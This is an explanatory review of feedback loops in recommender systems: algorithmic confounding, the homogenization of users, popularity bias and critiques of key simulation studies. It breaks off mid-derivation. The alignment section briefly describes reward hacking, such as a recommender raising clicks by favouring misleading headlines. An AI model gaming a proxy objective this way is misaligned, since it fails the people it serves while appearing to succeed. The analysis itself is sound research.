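# Feedback loops and homogenization in recommender-systems research, and their parallels with AI alignment

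## How a recommender comes to learn from its own recommendations

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Online shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks all use them. Most systems estimate how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item, and put the most likely ones at the top of a list. The estimates come from records of past behaviour, and once a service has been running for a while, much of that behaviour is a response to its earlier lists. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations influence behaviour and the platform trains its next recommender on records of that behaviour.

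Researchers in recommendation and information retrieval have studied the consequences of recommenders learning from their own recommendations since the 2000s. These include users becoming more alike and popular items becoming more popular. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have described failures that look very similar.

### From a log to a ranked list

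A hypothetical film service has three users and five films. In its log, a 1 means the user has watched the film, and a 0 means no viewing was recorded.

| | Heist | Spy | Musical | Ballet | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. If Ana and Ben both watched the film *Spy*, and Ben also watched *Musical*, then *Musical* is a reasonable guess for Ana. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) credits the developers of Tapestry, the first recommender system, with coining the term. The method needs no description of the films, unlike content filtering, the main alternative. For content filtering, the internet radio service Pandora paid trained analysts to score each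 song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

The best-known form of collaborative filtering is matrix factorization. It gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, the vector $p_u$, and each item *i* a vector $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted score is their dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = q_i \cdot p_u$$

Suppose there are two numbers per vector, which happen to track thrillers and music. If Ana's vector is (1.0, 0.1) and Musical's is (0.3, 0.8), the score is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. Ballet, at (0, 0.9), scores 0.09 for Ana. Musical therefore goes higher on Ana's list. In practice nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. The system finds them by minimizing

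$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - q_i \cdot p_u)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the squared gap between each known rating and its prediction. The second penalizes large numbers, to keep the model from fitting quirks in the known ratings at the expense of predicting the unknown ones. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Koren and colleagues wrote that formula for explicit feedback, such as star ratings. Most services have far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Hu, Koren and Volinsky explained in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that implicit feedback is harder to use because it contains no clear dislikes. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Viewing is ambiguous too, because someone whose television was on may have been asleep.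 The paper's model fits every cell of the table, including the zeros, and weights each cell by a confidence of $1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, where $r_{ui}$ is the number of viewings. Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well, which gives one full viewing 41 times the weight of a blank.

The method of Hu and colleagues computes a film's vector by multiplying by that film's column of the table. When it fits the zeros, a film whose column is all zeros, like the Western, gets a vector of zeros and a score of zero for every user. The film falls to the bottom of every list, where users are unlikely to watch it, so its score is unlikely to change. A service can avoid this by also using descriptions of films, as the Disney+ homepage does. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) represents each title partly by numbers that a language model derives from its synopsis, genre and cast.

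Current systems use large neural networks instead of the simple product, but they still score items and sort them by score. The Disney+ model predicts whether a user will engage with a title and for how long. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the streaming service Yandex Music that predicts several scores for each candidate and orders the list by a weighted sum with fixed weights.

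### Once around the loop

```
 scores  →  ranked list  →  user's choice  →  log
   ↑                                           │
   └──────────────  retraining  ───────────────┘
```

A recommender first influences the data it learns from by choosing what users see. In spring 2022, the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these random insertions with ordinary recommendations, restricting both logs to the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The mean watch ratio, the share of a video's length that the user played, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random insertions. Some of that gap presumably arises because the recommender matches people with videos they are likely to finish. Placement in the list may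 also contribute, but the released data omit each video's position, so the two effects cannot be separated. An analyst who used the ordinary log to estimate how these users respond to these videos in general would overstate the response by a factor of about 2.5.

A click reflects an item's place in the list as well as the user's interest in it. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) analysed ten million recommendations of research articles, shown in lists of six by the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. The software shuffled about half of the lists at random. In the shuffled lists, the top place drew 53% more clicks on Sowiport, and 87% more on JabRef, than it would have if users had ignored position. Some small user studies had found no such effect, but they had far less data from ordinary use. Relevance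 also affected clicks, since a place drew about 29% more of them when the shuffle put the most relevant article there.

The user then chooses an item. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates this step by having each user pick the item with the highest value of $n^{-0.8} \times P$, where *n* is the item's place in the list and *P* is how good it looks to that user beforehand. An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as good as the item in first place to be chosen over it. People also find things without the recommender, through search or a friend's tip, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models these independent choices alongside the recommended ones. The loop weakens as users make more independent choices.

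Engineers then decide what from the log goes into the training data. Khokher and colleagues keep only a profile's first viewing of each title, because they want the model to predict discoveries. The model also needs examples of what a user did not want, and for these they draw titles at random from the catalogue. Using titles that the user had seen and passed over would have meant matching the viewing log against a record of everything shown, which required too many resources at first, and random titles worked well in their tests. As a result, the model is trained to treat some titles as unwanted even though the user was never shown them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, call the general problem exposure bias: users see only part of the catalogue, so a missing interaction does not always mean a lack of interest.

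A recommender learns from its own recommendations when it is retrained on logs of how people responded to them, and retraining happens often. Disney+ retrains its ranker several times a week. The streaming service Tubi retrained its model every day for the online tests in *TubiFM* (2026). Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day, trains continually on incoming logs, according to *TAGR* (2026). Retraining creates a feedback loop only if the new training data depends on what the system decided, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains. A service could remove that dependence by retraining only on responses to randomly chosen videos, but it would then show people a great many videos they abandon. Ordinary logs mix users' own preferences with the influence of earlier recommendations, which researchers call algorithmic confounding.

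### Testing a recommender on an old log

Developers usually test a new recommender on old data before any user sees it. In this offline evaluation, they withhold part of the log, train the recommender on the rest, and check how many withheld items appear near the top of its lists. Suppose they withhold Ana's viewing of Spy. A recommender that lists Spy for Ana scores a hit. Another lists the Western, which Ana might have loved but was never offered. It scores nothing, because the table has a 0 in that cell. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a systematic bias in the test.

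A bigger log from the same service would not help if the service still never offered Ana the Western. Tian and Ekstrand (2020) point out in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* that statistical reweighting cannot help either when the old system never showed the user the item, because there is no response to reweight. To measure the effect of these missing responses, they simulated users whose true tastes they knew, let those users consume some of what they liked, and ran a standard offline test on the resulting log. The test compared a perfect recommender, which had access to the true tastes, with one that offered everybody the same bestsellers.

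In the simulation the researchers judged most realistic, fitted to purchases on the video-game service Steam, users mostly came across popular games. The perfect recommender beat the bestseller list in only 5% of runs on recall, the share of withheld items that were recommended, but in every run on precision, the share of recommended items that had been withheld. In simulations where tastes fell into correlated groups, it almost always won on every measure. How badly an offline test misleads therefore depends on how people come across items and how their tastes are distributed, and ordinary logs don't directly record either.

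Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ran a comparable check on real people. They ranked about a hundred model configurations by offline tests and again by much more complete feedback, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, tau never exceeded 0.43. On KuaiRec, in which 1,411 Kuaishou users saw almost all of 3,327 videos, tau lay between −0.17 and −0.59, so the offline test tended to rank the better models lower. The KuaiRec result needs some caution because the experiment treated watch time as a rating for some models and could not split the data by date. The more complete MovieLens feedback came from only 51 people. Still, neither dataset gives much reason to trust offline tests to rank models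 with similar scores.

Researchers still use offline tests because they have few alternatives. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of one branch of the field, found that 88% of studies evaluated offline, 8% ran user studies, and only one paper reported a live experiment. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) call offline evaluation an imperfect proxy for live performance, but expect it to remain the main method because companies keep their systems private and outsiders cannot verify live results.

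Companies can run A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to the old system or the new one and compare the results. Tubi's tests covered millions of viewers for a week, with total viewing time as the main measure. Such a test records real responses to the new lists, which old logs don't contain. But a week is a short time to measure effects that build up over many rounds of retraining.

### Measuring similarity and concentration

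Two measures recur in studies of those slower effects. The Jaccard index is the number of items two users share, divided by the number of items that either has consumed:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}$$

where $D_u$ is the set of items that user *u* has consumed. In the table, Ana and Ben share one film (Spy) out of three, so their index is 1/3. Ben and Chloe also score 1/3, and Ana and Chloe score 0. The average is 0.22. Researchers use a rise in this overlap as a sign of homogenization.

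The Gini coefficient measures how unequally consumption spreads over the catalogue. Sort the *n* items from least to most consumed, write $x_k$ for the number of users who consumed the *k*-th, and compute

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\,x_k}{n \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k}$$

The five films have 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 viewers, which gives 10/30, or 0.33. Equal viewing of all films would give 0. If all viewing went to one film, the result would be 0.8, or closer to 1 with a larger catalogue.

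In one round of the loop, the service recommends Musical to Ana, Heist to Ben and Spy to Chloe, and each of them watches the recommended film. Ana and Ben have now seen the same films, so their index is 1. The other two pairs each have an index of 1/2, and the average has tripled to 0.67. The Western still has no viewers, the other four films have 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the Gini coefficient has risen slightly to 0.36.

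Some of the rise in similarity occurs simply because users have watched more films. Once everyone has seen three of the five films, any two people must have at least one in common. A rise in the raw Jaccard index is therefore weak evidence of homogenization, and Chaney and colleagues compare theirs with the overlap the same users would show under ideal recommendations. Users can also be alike without their viewing being concentrated on a few films. If all three users watched all five films, every pair would have a Jaccard index of 1, but the Gini coefficient would be 0 because each film would have the same number of viewers.

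### Alignment, and the two questions

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A recommender's designers may want it to show people what they will be glad to have watched, but a computer cannot count that directly. They therefore optimize a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as clicks or viewing time. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide to a goal once someone makes it the target. Reward hacking is one form of this problem, in which a system scores well on the proxy objective but fails the intended goal, as when a recommender gains clicks by favouring misleading headlines.

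Designers and users may also intend different things. A lecture in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recommender Systems II* (2022) works through the case of an owner who wants revenue. If the owner earns $r_j$ whenever user *i* takes item *j*, and the user takes it with probability $p_{ij}$, the owner will prefer to recommend *j* over *k* whenever

$$\frac{r_j}{r_k} > \frac{p_{ik}}{p_{ij}}$$

An item that earns twice as much as another ranks above it even if the user is only slightly more than half as likely to want it. The user gets a worse list, but this is not reward hacking, because the system does what its owner intends.

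Recommender researchers and alignment researchers have both written about systems that optimize a proxy for what people want while changing the data they learn from. Do the two literatures describe the same failures and mechanisms, or only use similar words? Did they draw on each other's work or reach their conclusions independently?

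## Algorithmic confounding and the growing similarity of users

When a service recommends a musical to Ana and she watches it, the log records a 1 whether she loves musicals or just took whatever was at the top of the list. Collecting more data does not remove the ambiguity, because the service recommends musicals mostly to people who already seem to like them. Taste affects both what the service recommends and what people watch, so it is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two things an analyst is trying to relate.

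Researchers use the term algorithmic confounding in slightly different ways. In the "Algorithmically confounded" section of *Bit by Bit*, a book on social research with digital data, it covers any pattern that the goals of a system's designers introduce into the data. Chaney and colleagues use it more narrowly, for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations.

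In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), engineers at the advertising company Criteo, argue that common engineering practices introduce confounding even when a platform can record what it showed and why. These practices include feature engineering (choosing and condensing a model's inputs), A/B testing, and splitting a system into separate modules. Each can lead a model to leave out recorded information that influenced both the recommendation and the user's response.

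Chaney and colleagues simulated a platform to find out what happens when it keeps retraining on confounded data. They used a simulation because they needed to know what users would have chosen under perfect recommendations, which no real service can provide.

### How the simulated users choose

The utility that user *u* gets from item *i* has two parts:

$$V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}$$

$P_{ui}$ is the part the user can judge beforehand, and $Q_{ui}$ is the part the user can't. The platform has access to neither. Each user has 20 preference weights and each item has 20 attribute weights, and each set adds up to 1. The dot product of the two sets gives the expected utility, to which the simulation adds a very small random variation. Some tastes are much more common than others, but attributes are spread fairly evenly over the catalogue so that everyone can find something suitable.

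The known part is a share $\eta_{ui}$ of the total, so that $P_{ui} = \eta_{ui}V_{ui}$. The share averages 0.98. At every step each user takes exactly one item, and never the same item twice:

$$i_u(t) = \arg\max_i \; f(\text{rank}_{u,t}(i)) \cdot P_{ui}, \qquad f(n) = n^{-0.8}$$

Suppose a user would get 0.30 in utility from the film ranked first and 0.50 from the film ranked second, and can judge 98% of each. The first film scores 0.294 × 1 = 0.294, and the second scores 0.490 × 0.574 = 0.281. The user therefore picks the first film and gives up 0.20 in utility.

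The log now contains a choice that the ranking caused. If a second user made the same choice for the same reason, retraining will tend to move the two users' vectors closer together. Their next lists will have more in common, and the ranking will again favour shared items over better ones. Chaney and colleagues chose this *f* to approximate the effect of rank on clicks in real data, and found that their results held for other choices of *f*.

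### Six recommenders in ten worlds

The simulation compares six ways of ranking the catalogue.

| Recommender | What it ranks items by |
|---|---|
| Popularity | Number of users who have taken the item, so everyone gets the same list |
| Content filtering | Match between the item's attributes and preferences estimated from the user's past choices |
| Matrix factorization | Dot product of user and item vectors learned from the log |
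| Social filtering | Choices of the user's connections in a social network |
| Random | Nothing |
| Ideal | The user's true utility, $V_{ui}$ |

Each simulated world has 100 users and gains ten new items at every step. Chaney and colleagues ran ten worlds with different random seeds and averaged the results. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 intervals, but the phases it describes add up to 100 steps, which would produce 1,000 items.

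In the single-training condition, users receive random recommendations of the newest items for 50 steps. The recommender then trains once, and its rankings are used for another 50 steps. In the repeated-training condition, the random phase lasts only ten steps, and the recommender retrains on the whole log at each of the remaining 90 steps. In both conditions, the simulation mixes new items into the recommended lists to represent items people find in other ways.

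### Useful and excess similarity

Some homogenization is useful, since two people who love ballet will watch many of the same ballets if a service works well. Chaney and colleagues acknowledge that users' viewing would overlap even with optimal recommendations, so they wanted to measure only the overlap that users' tastes do not warrant.

They pair each user with the one whom the recommender represents as most similar, judging by the angle between the two users' vectors. They take the Jaccard index of the pair's choices so far and subtract the index that the same two people would have had under ideal recommendations:

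$$\Delta J_{uv}(t) = J_{uv}^{\text{recommender}}(t) - J_{uv}^{\text{ideal}}(t)$$

Suppose matrix factorization pairs Ana with Chloe, and after 100 steps each has taken 100 items. If they share 40 items, their Jaccard index is 40/160 = 0.25. Under ideal recommendations they would have shared only 20, for an index of 20/180 = 0.11, so the excess is 0.14.

When the recommenders were trained only once, similarity between users rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back to it. When they were trained repeatedly, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing as the feedback loop continued. Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly paired users and found that the whole population became more alike under every recommender except the random one. The popularity recommender had the largest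 effect and content filtering the smallest, while matrix factorization and social filtering had roughly equal effects in between.

The effects varied between users. For every recommendation algorithm, users who got less utility relative to the ideal platform generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the recommender's short vectors capture minority tastes poorly, which pushes those users towards choices that suit them less. This is plausible, but the correlation does not establish that homogenization caused the loss of utility. Under ideal recommendations, a user with unusual tastes has little in common with anybody, so almost any error by the recommender could both reduce that user's utility and count as excess similarity.

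Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization produced a higher Gini coefficient, meaning that consumption was more concentrated on popular items. Neighbours can overlap heavily without any film being popular with everyone, for instance if users fall into ten groups that each watch different films. A designer who monitors only the similarity of neighbours would miss this concentration.

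### A re-implementation and one line of code

Three years later, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues at Princeton (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without seeking the original code, and presented it in *T-RECS* as a demonstration of their open-source Python package for simulating recommenders. They ran 400 trials per recommender instead of ten and used a different matrix factorization algorithm. Their simulation reproduced the main pattern, in which homogenization was much greater with repeated training than with a single training, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal one.

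The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The original description left several details open, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after the simulation had mixed it in. Lucherini and colleagues ruled out many possible versions and chose the one whose results were closest to the original. That was reasonable for a software demonstration, but it means they chose the version partly because it matched. The original graphs also showed no spread between runs, so the group could not tell which small differences were noise. They reported only on similarity, leaving the findings about utility and the Gini coefficient without a replication.

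The same group found a more serious problem by accident. Early in the work, they assumed that the simulation should pair each user with the one whose true preferences were most similar. Chaney and colleagues had instead paired users by the recommender's own representation of them, which changes each time it retrains. The two versions differ by one line of code. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports results for both. All the recommenders homogenized users more than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized them less than the ideal when users were paired by true preferences.

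For example, suppose Ben's tastes are the closest to Ana's, but matrix factorization has failed to detect this.

| Ana's partner | Items shared, matrix factorization | Items shared, ideal | Difference in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe, most similar according to the recommender | 40 | 20 | 0.25 − 0.11 = +0.14 |
| Ben, most similar in true preferences | 25 | 50 | 0.14 − 0.33 = −0.19 |

The recommender gives similar lists to users it represents as similar, so pairing users by that representation is likely to select pairs that overlap more than they should. For the popularity recommender, the rule doesn't identify a partner because every user has the same representation.

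Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but they measure different things, and the original pairing cannot support a claim that people with similar tastes become too much alike. The result for random pairs is safer because the recommender does not affect which users are compared. It is also compatible with the result for true neighbours, since a recommender with a crude model of its users could push everyone towards the same items while failing to bring together those who share a taste. However, Lucherini and colleagues graphed only pairs matched by similarity, so the random-pair result still rests on the original ten worlds.

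Not every recommender makes users more similar. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the neural recommenders LightGCN and MultiVAE strongly increased similarity between simulated users as those users relied more on recommendations. The neural model NeuMF and a simple method based on similarities between items reduced similarity between users when reliance was high. When users followed recommendations 80% of the time, their similarity rose steadily over 24 rounds with LightGCN and stayed flat with NeuMF.

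The Jaccard index counts only identical items, so it can miss other growth in similarity. Lucherini and colleagues describe two users who are each loyal to a different creator. If the creators gradually make more similar work, the users' consumption becomes more alike, but their Jaccard index does not change. To explore this, the group extended the simulation with creators who adjust their output towards whatever users have just chosen. Individual creators' output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one, so recommendation cannot be the whole cause.

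They also concluded that users became more alike in these runs, using a different measure, the average distance between the typical items that two users consume. But they report that this distance *increased* beyond the ideal level, which by their definition would mean that users had grown further apart. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, the extension is better evidence about creators than about users.

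### Is confounding the cause?

Chaney and colleagues attribute the excess similarity to the feedback loop, mainly because the similarity appears with repeated training and fades after a single training. But the two conditions also differ in other ways. With repeated training, users spend 90 steps with the recommender instead of 50, and the recommender learns from only ten steps of random exposure, instead of 50, before it starts to influence the log. Repeated training also lets the recommender rank new items. After a single training, it can rank only the items that existed at step 50, and each user can take each item only once. As users work through the best of those, they turn to the new items that the simulation mixes in at random, which alone might bring similarity back down.

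A cleaner test would retrain both recommenders at every step, one on the ordinary log and the other on responses to randomly chosen items. In a roughly similar preliminary trial with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the log to offset the influence of recommendations could raise utility and reduce homogenization at the same time. This suggests that confounding causes at least part of the excess homogenization, although they left a full study for later.

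Excess similarity can also arise with no confounded data at all. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who choose 20 items out of 200 without knowing beforehand how much they will like them. An item's value to a user is

$$x_{i,n} = v_{i,n} + \beta v_n$$

where $v_{i,n}$ is user *i*'s personal taste for item *n*, $v_n$ is a value common to everyone, and β sets how much the common part matters. The recommender knows the common values from the start and never trains on a log. Users still had the highest average Jaccard index with these recommendations. It was lower when an oracle told them the true value of everything, and lowest when they had no recommendations.

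The reason is that the recommender can give people information only about what they have in common, $v_n$, so everyone receives the same information and converges on the same part of the catalogue. Aridor and colleagues also show that similarity can be too low. Without recommendations, users explored different parts of the catalogue and missed items that most of them would have liked, so their choices overlapped less than they would have with full information. Up to a point, a service that made their choices more similar would be helping them.

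### What the users know and want

Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations made users both better off and more alike, while Chaney and colleagues found that users became more alike without a matching gain in utility. Much of the difference probably comes from what the simulated users know.

The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' paper are better informed than the 98% figure suggests. If every user knew exactly 98% of every item's utility, or exactly half, they would still rank the items correctly, because multiplying every utility by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged. Users can misrank items only if the share they know varies from item to item, and in the simulation it varies very little. The paper gives the variance as 0.00001, a standard deviation of about 0.003, so users will rarely misrank two items whose utilities differ by more than 1%.

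These users therefore have almost nothing to learn from a recommendation. The recommender can only put the items they already favour near the top, where the penalty for rank is small, so a good ranking merely avoids the harm that a mistaken one would do. This describes someone picking among familiar television series fairly well, but not someone looking for a new author, which is the kind of problem that recommenders exist to solve. In *Recommendation System Simulations*, Chaney (2021) later named modelling how users choose as one of two key challenges in building such simulations, along with modelling how users come across items that the platform did not recommend.

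The simulation also has no general quality. Every item's attribute weights add up to 1, so an item can suit common tastes better than rare ones, but it cannot simply be well made. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, included quality by defining utility as

$$U(j,i) = q_i - |p_j - g_i|$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of item *i*, $g_i$ is its genre as a point on a line, and $p_j$ is the point that user *j* likes best. Recommenders based on past consumption drew users with unusual tastes towards mainstream genres, much as Chaney and colleagues would expect. Compared with having no recommendations, users got items that were further from their preferred genre but of higher quality. Whether homogenization hurts someone then depends on which of the two effects is larger, and a simulation without quality can show only the cost.

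Chaney and colleagues keep users' tastes fixed in their simulation, which usefully gives "ideal recommendations" a stable definition and ensures that any growth in similarity comes from behaviour. It also means that the results are no evidence that recommenders make people *want* the same things. Other models let tastes change. Tang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, adds users' psychology and social relationships to the loop and proves that, under the model's assumptions, the recommender's representations of users inevitably become more alike.

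The simulation probably underestimates the effect because it makes the simplifying assumption that an item's utility doesn't depend on what else the user has seen. A user's tenth heist film is worth as much as it would be if they had never seen one. Chaney and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a varied collection were worth more than a repetitive one.

### Does utility fall?

The paper's title includes the words "Decreases Utility", but its abstract makes the weaker claim that the loop homogenizes behaviour "without increasing utility", and the conclusion repeats that claim. The results fit the weaker claim better. Chaney and colleagues plot each user's utility relative to the ideal platform, so a shortfall shows that the recommender is imperfect, not that users became worse off as the loop went on or would have been better off without recommendations. To establish a decrease,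 they would need to compare utility early and late in a run, or with and without the recommender, and they report neither comparison.

*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) had already proved a lasting shortfall in a different model, from which Chaney and colleagues adapted their simulation. In that model, a series of users each choose one item. Each user knows their private liking for every item but relies on the platform's scores for its quality, which the platform calculates by averaging earlier users' ratings.

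The average ratings are biased because guests choose hotels for different reasons. Many guests book a hotel at the top of the list because of its score, without any special liking for it. A hotel far down the list attracts only people who particularly want what it offers, such as a room on the waterfront, and they rate it highly. These ratings make it look better than it is, relative to the top hotel. More data does not help, because new guests choose hotels in the same way. Schmit and Riquelme prove that the total loss then grows in proportion to the number of users, so the average loss per user does not shrink to zero.

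The proof requires that private liking add either 1 or 0 to an item's value and that the best two items be fairly close in quality. With 100 items and a 1-in-50 chance that a user particularly likes any one of them, the gap must be less than 0.86, which is not very restrictive. The loss also kept growing in simulations with other patterns of liking. As in the later paper, though, Schmit and Riquelme measure the loss against the best possible choice. Both papers support the claim that a platform which ignores its own influence can remain permanently short of the best it could do, but neither shows that users end up worse off than they started.

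### Popularity that depends on chance

If a recommender steers many users towards the same items, it matters whether those are the items that most people would like. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, examined this with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. Their set-up has a "teacher", a table of the true probabilities that each user will accept each item, and a "student", a matrix factorization model that tries to learn the table from users' responses. The teacher's probabilities are

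$$R^{\text{teacher}} = \beta + (1-\beta)\,PQ^{T}$$

Here $PQ^T$ holds the probabilities that come from users' tastes and items' features, and β is the chance that a user accepts an item regardless of both. (These symbols are unrelated to the *P*, *Q* and β of the earlier models.) The student starts with responses for 0.1% of the table. At each step it recommends one item to every user, records who accepts, and retrains.

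Under the greedy strategy, the student always recommends the item it predicts the user is most likely to accept. Burghardt and Lerman illustrate the problem with a simplified student that has one number per user and one per item, and multiplies the two to make its prediction. The item with the largest number ranks first for every user, so everyone gets the same recommendation. The items' numbers depend heavily on the few responses the student started with, and a different start would have put a different item first.

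The full simulation, which used five numbers per user, behaved similarly. Under the greedy strategy, the popularity of items halfway through a run was a poorer guide to their true appeal and varied more between runs. Both problems grew worse as β increased. The researchers also generated a new teacher for each run, which would by itself change which items deserved to be popular, but they report that keeping the same teacher made no significant difference.

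An ε-greedy strategy, which occasionally recommends a random item, made items' popularity more consistent between runs and closer to their true appeal. The student's prediction error fell nearly as low as when all its recommendations were random. Users also accepted more of its recommendations than under the greedy strategy, even though some were random, because the better data improved the rest.

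This comparison isolates the effect of confounded data better than the comparison between single and repeated training, because the student retrains at every step under both strategies and only the choice of items differs. Users also see one item at a time, so rank cannot be the cause of the instability. But Burghardt and Lerman did not measure how similar users' choices were, so their work does not replicate the homogenization result. When the chance of accepting an item regardless of taste varied randomly across users and items, ε-greedy remained more stable, but its gain in accepted items became very slight.

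## Popularity bias and its growth under retraining

Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to favour popular items more than users' preferences warrant. Researchers studied a version of it in web search before most of the work on recommenders appeared. In the early 2000s, Google ranked web pages partly by PageRank, a score that is high for pages with many links from other well-linked pages. People found the top pages, some linked to them from their own sites, and the new links helped keep those pages on top. Recommenders can entrench popular items in a similar way.

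### Popular pages and search engines

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages that started with the most links gained more than 70% of the new ones, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. However, relative to the number of links they already had, the pages just below the top 20% gained links faster than the top 20% did.

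Cho and Roy could not observe a web without search engines, so they compared two models. In the first, people follow links at random, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity *P*, the share of users who like it. In the second, everyone relies on one search engine that always lists the same pages in order of popularity. Data on real searches suggested that visits fall with rank as $\text{rank}^{-3/2}$, and a crawl of the web suggested that rank depends on popularity as $P^{-3/2}$. Putting the two together gives

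$$\text{visits} \propto \left(P^{-3/2}\right)^{-3/2} = P^{9/4}$$

A page that 90% of users like would then get 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like, instead of nine times as many. In the paper's example, an excellent new page took 66 times as long to become popular.

In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) checked the prediction against browser-toolbar records of traffic to 28,164 pages. They estimated that under the search model, traffic would grow as the number of links to the power 1.8, but the measured exponent was about 0.8. A page with 100 times as many links as another would get about 4,000 times the traffic under the search model and 100 times under random surfing, but in the data it got about 40 times.

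Fortunato and colleagues explain this by the fact that people search for specific things. A page about repairing accordions competes only with the few pages that match the query, so it can rank first with hardly any links. When they added the measured spread in the number of results per query to the model, it fitted the traffic data closely. They compared pages at a single time and did not follow them as they grew, so their result does not contradict Cho and Roy's link counts, but it does undermine the 66-fold delay, which depends on everyone receiving the same list.

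Personalization could protect niche items in a recommender much as specific queries protect niche pages in search. But a recommender usually has no query, so it has to infer what a user wants from the log, which contains little about unpopular items.

### Three sources of skew

Some items would be more popular than others even without a recommender. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) calls this natural bias and attributes it to better quality, lower prices and broader appeal. The log of what people watch is skewed further, because they can only watch what they come across. The recommendation algorithm may then add more skew.

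Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 400 would enjoy *Heist* and 200 would enjoy *Western*. The service has shown *Heist* to 80% of the users who would enjoy it, but *Western* to only 20% of the users who would enjoy that film, and all of these users watched what they were shown. It then trains a recommender on the log and recommends one film to each user.

| | Heist | Western | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
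| Users who would enjoy it | 400 | 200 | 2 to 1 |
| Viewings in the log | 320 | 40 | 8 to 1 |
| Recommendations | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 |

An analyst who has only the log and the recommendations can see the increase from 8 to 19, but cannot tell how much of the 8 reflects taste. Chen and colleagues define popularity bias as recommending popular items more often than "their popularity would warrant". By that definition, a recommender that kept exactly to the 8-to-1 ratio would be unbiased, although users' tastes warrant only 2 to 1.

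In data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of interactions, a figure that reflects both natural skew and skew from logging. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained a matrix factorization model on these data and found that the same 20% filled more than 99.7% of the places in its recommendations, and the top 0.6% filled more than 63%.

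Some of that amplification is reasonable. Suppose every user has a 51% chance of enjoying Heist and a 49% chance of enjoying Western, and the service knows nothing else about them. If it can recommend only one, it should recommend Heist to everyone. Sorting by score then gives Heist all the exposure because of a small difference in appeal, even when the scores are perfectly accurate.

### Why collaborative filtering favours popular items

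The scores themselves also tend to favour popular items. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, trace this to a common training method called Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR). BPR repeatedly takes a user, a film the user has watched and a film the user has not, and adjusts their vectors so that the watched film scores higher. Each adjustment pulls the watched film's vector towards the user's. Over the whole log, the pull on film *i* is roughly proportional to

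$$\text{number of viewers of } i \;\times\; \text{average vector of those viewers}$$

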